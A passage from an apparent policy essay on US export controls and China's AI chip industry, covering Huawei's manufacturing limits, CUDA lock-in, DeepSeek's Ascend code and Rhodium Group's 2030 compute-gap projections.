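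Operators can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, though this uses more electricity. China has plenty of cheap energy, and its harder problem is making enough chips.

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and China can't buy them. Its factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, whose light is too coarse to print the finest patterns in one pass, so they build up each pattern over several. Each extra pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, or the chip fails.

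Even so, AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China has several hundred of the older machines and concludes that they will "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon with its circuits. The number of finished chips will be lower, because some dies are faulty and each 910C uses two. In May 2026 Huawei also announced a manufacturing advance that it said would narrow the gap with TSMC, but Bloomberg's report in Fortune, *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), said it was unclear whether the unusual method could reach the leading edge.

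Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia, and he rejects Jensen Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. He also distinguishes AI chips from other industries in which China has become self-sufficient, which is another reason to doubt that chips will follow the same path as electric cars.

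Data centres are another way to measure the gap. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Two sites can't represent two countries, but a few bad production runs can't explain a difference this large.

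Market share is a less reliable guide to how much computing power China has. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share would rise if Nvidia sold less, even if Chinese output stayed flat, so it mainly shows how far buyers have switched to Chinese chips.

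Software also slows the switch. Developers have spent almost two decades writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips. They can move a standard model to Huawei's system fairly easily, but they have to rewrite the hand-tuned parts that make it fast. DeepSeek's method of managing traffic between its H800s, for example, would not work on an Ascend chip without new code.

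DeepSeek is now doing some of this work. It said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the code it uses to run them, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Other companies can build on that code, but it is for inference and doesn't show whether Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for the largest training runs.

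### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's chips will keep using its software and need Huawei's less. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* applies the scarcity argument to China's chips and the software around them. ITIF adds that a ban removes Chinese chipmakers' strongest competitor from their home market. Lee gives a similar warning in her essay on DeepSeek, although she is not known to have concluded that Nvidia should sell more.

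Beijing's own restrictions complicate this argument, because if officials keep Nvidia out, Huawei gets a protected market whatever Washington does. Rhodium Group made a similar point in July 2025, writing that keeping China hooked on American technology did not fit with Beijing's aim of ending that dependence. Lee's account of the early sanctions also supports this point.

Lee described one kind of mutual dependence as useful to both countries. She told Kuo that if foreign investors owned more of China's financial markets, a break between the countries would hurt everyone more and relations would be steadier. Dependence on chips is less balanced, because China would rely on a product that only the American side can withhold.

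The case against sales starts from China's shortage of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that three million H200s in a year would at least triple the computing power China could add domestically. That implies China could add no more than the equivalent of 1.5 million H200s on its own. The licences reported in May 2026 allowed about 750,000, which by the same calculation would raise China's additions by at least half. The chips would also keep working for years if Washington later stopped selling them, so a sale gives Washington less leverage than a rental it can end at any time.

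Rhodium Group has modelled a version of the rental option. It estimated how many times larger American computing capacity would be in 2030 than everything available to Chinese companies:

| US policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls and withdraw the H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

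For any given growth in Chinese output, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. The argument for keeping China dependent therefore holds only if the controls themselves cause the fast growth. Even then, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as if China had rented computing power and its own industry had stalled. But China would own its supply, and the United States would have lost the revenue and the leverage.

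The choice also depends on when the lead matters. Rhodium Group expects strict controls to double the gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. That would matter a great deal if AI systems can soon build their own successors and the leading country pulls further ahead. If progress is more gradual, the strength of China's chip industry in 2030 and beyond matters more, as does the risk Lee raised in January 2025 that outside pressure speeds China up.
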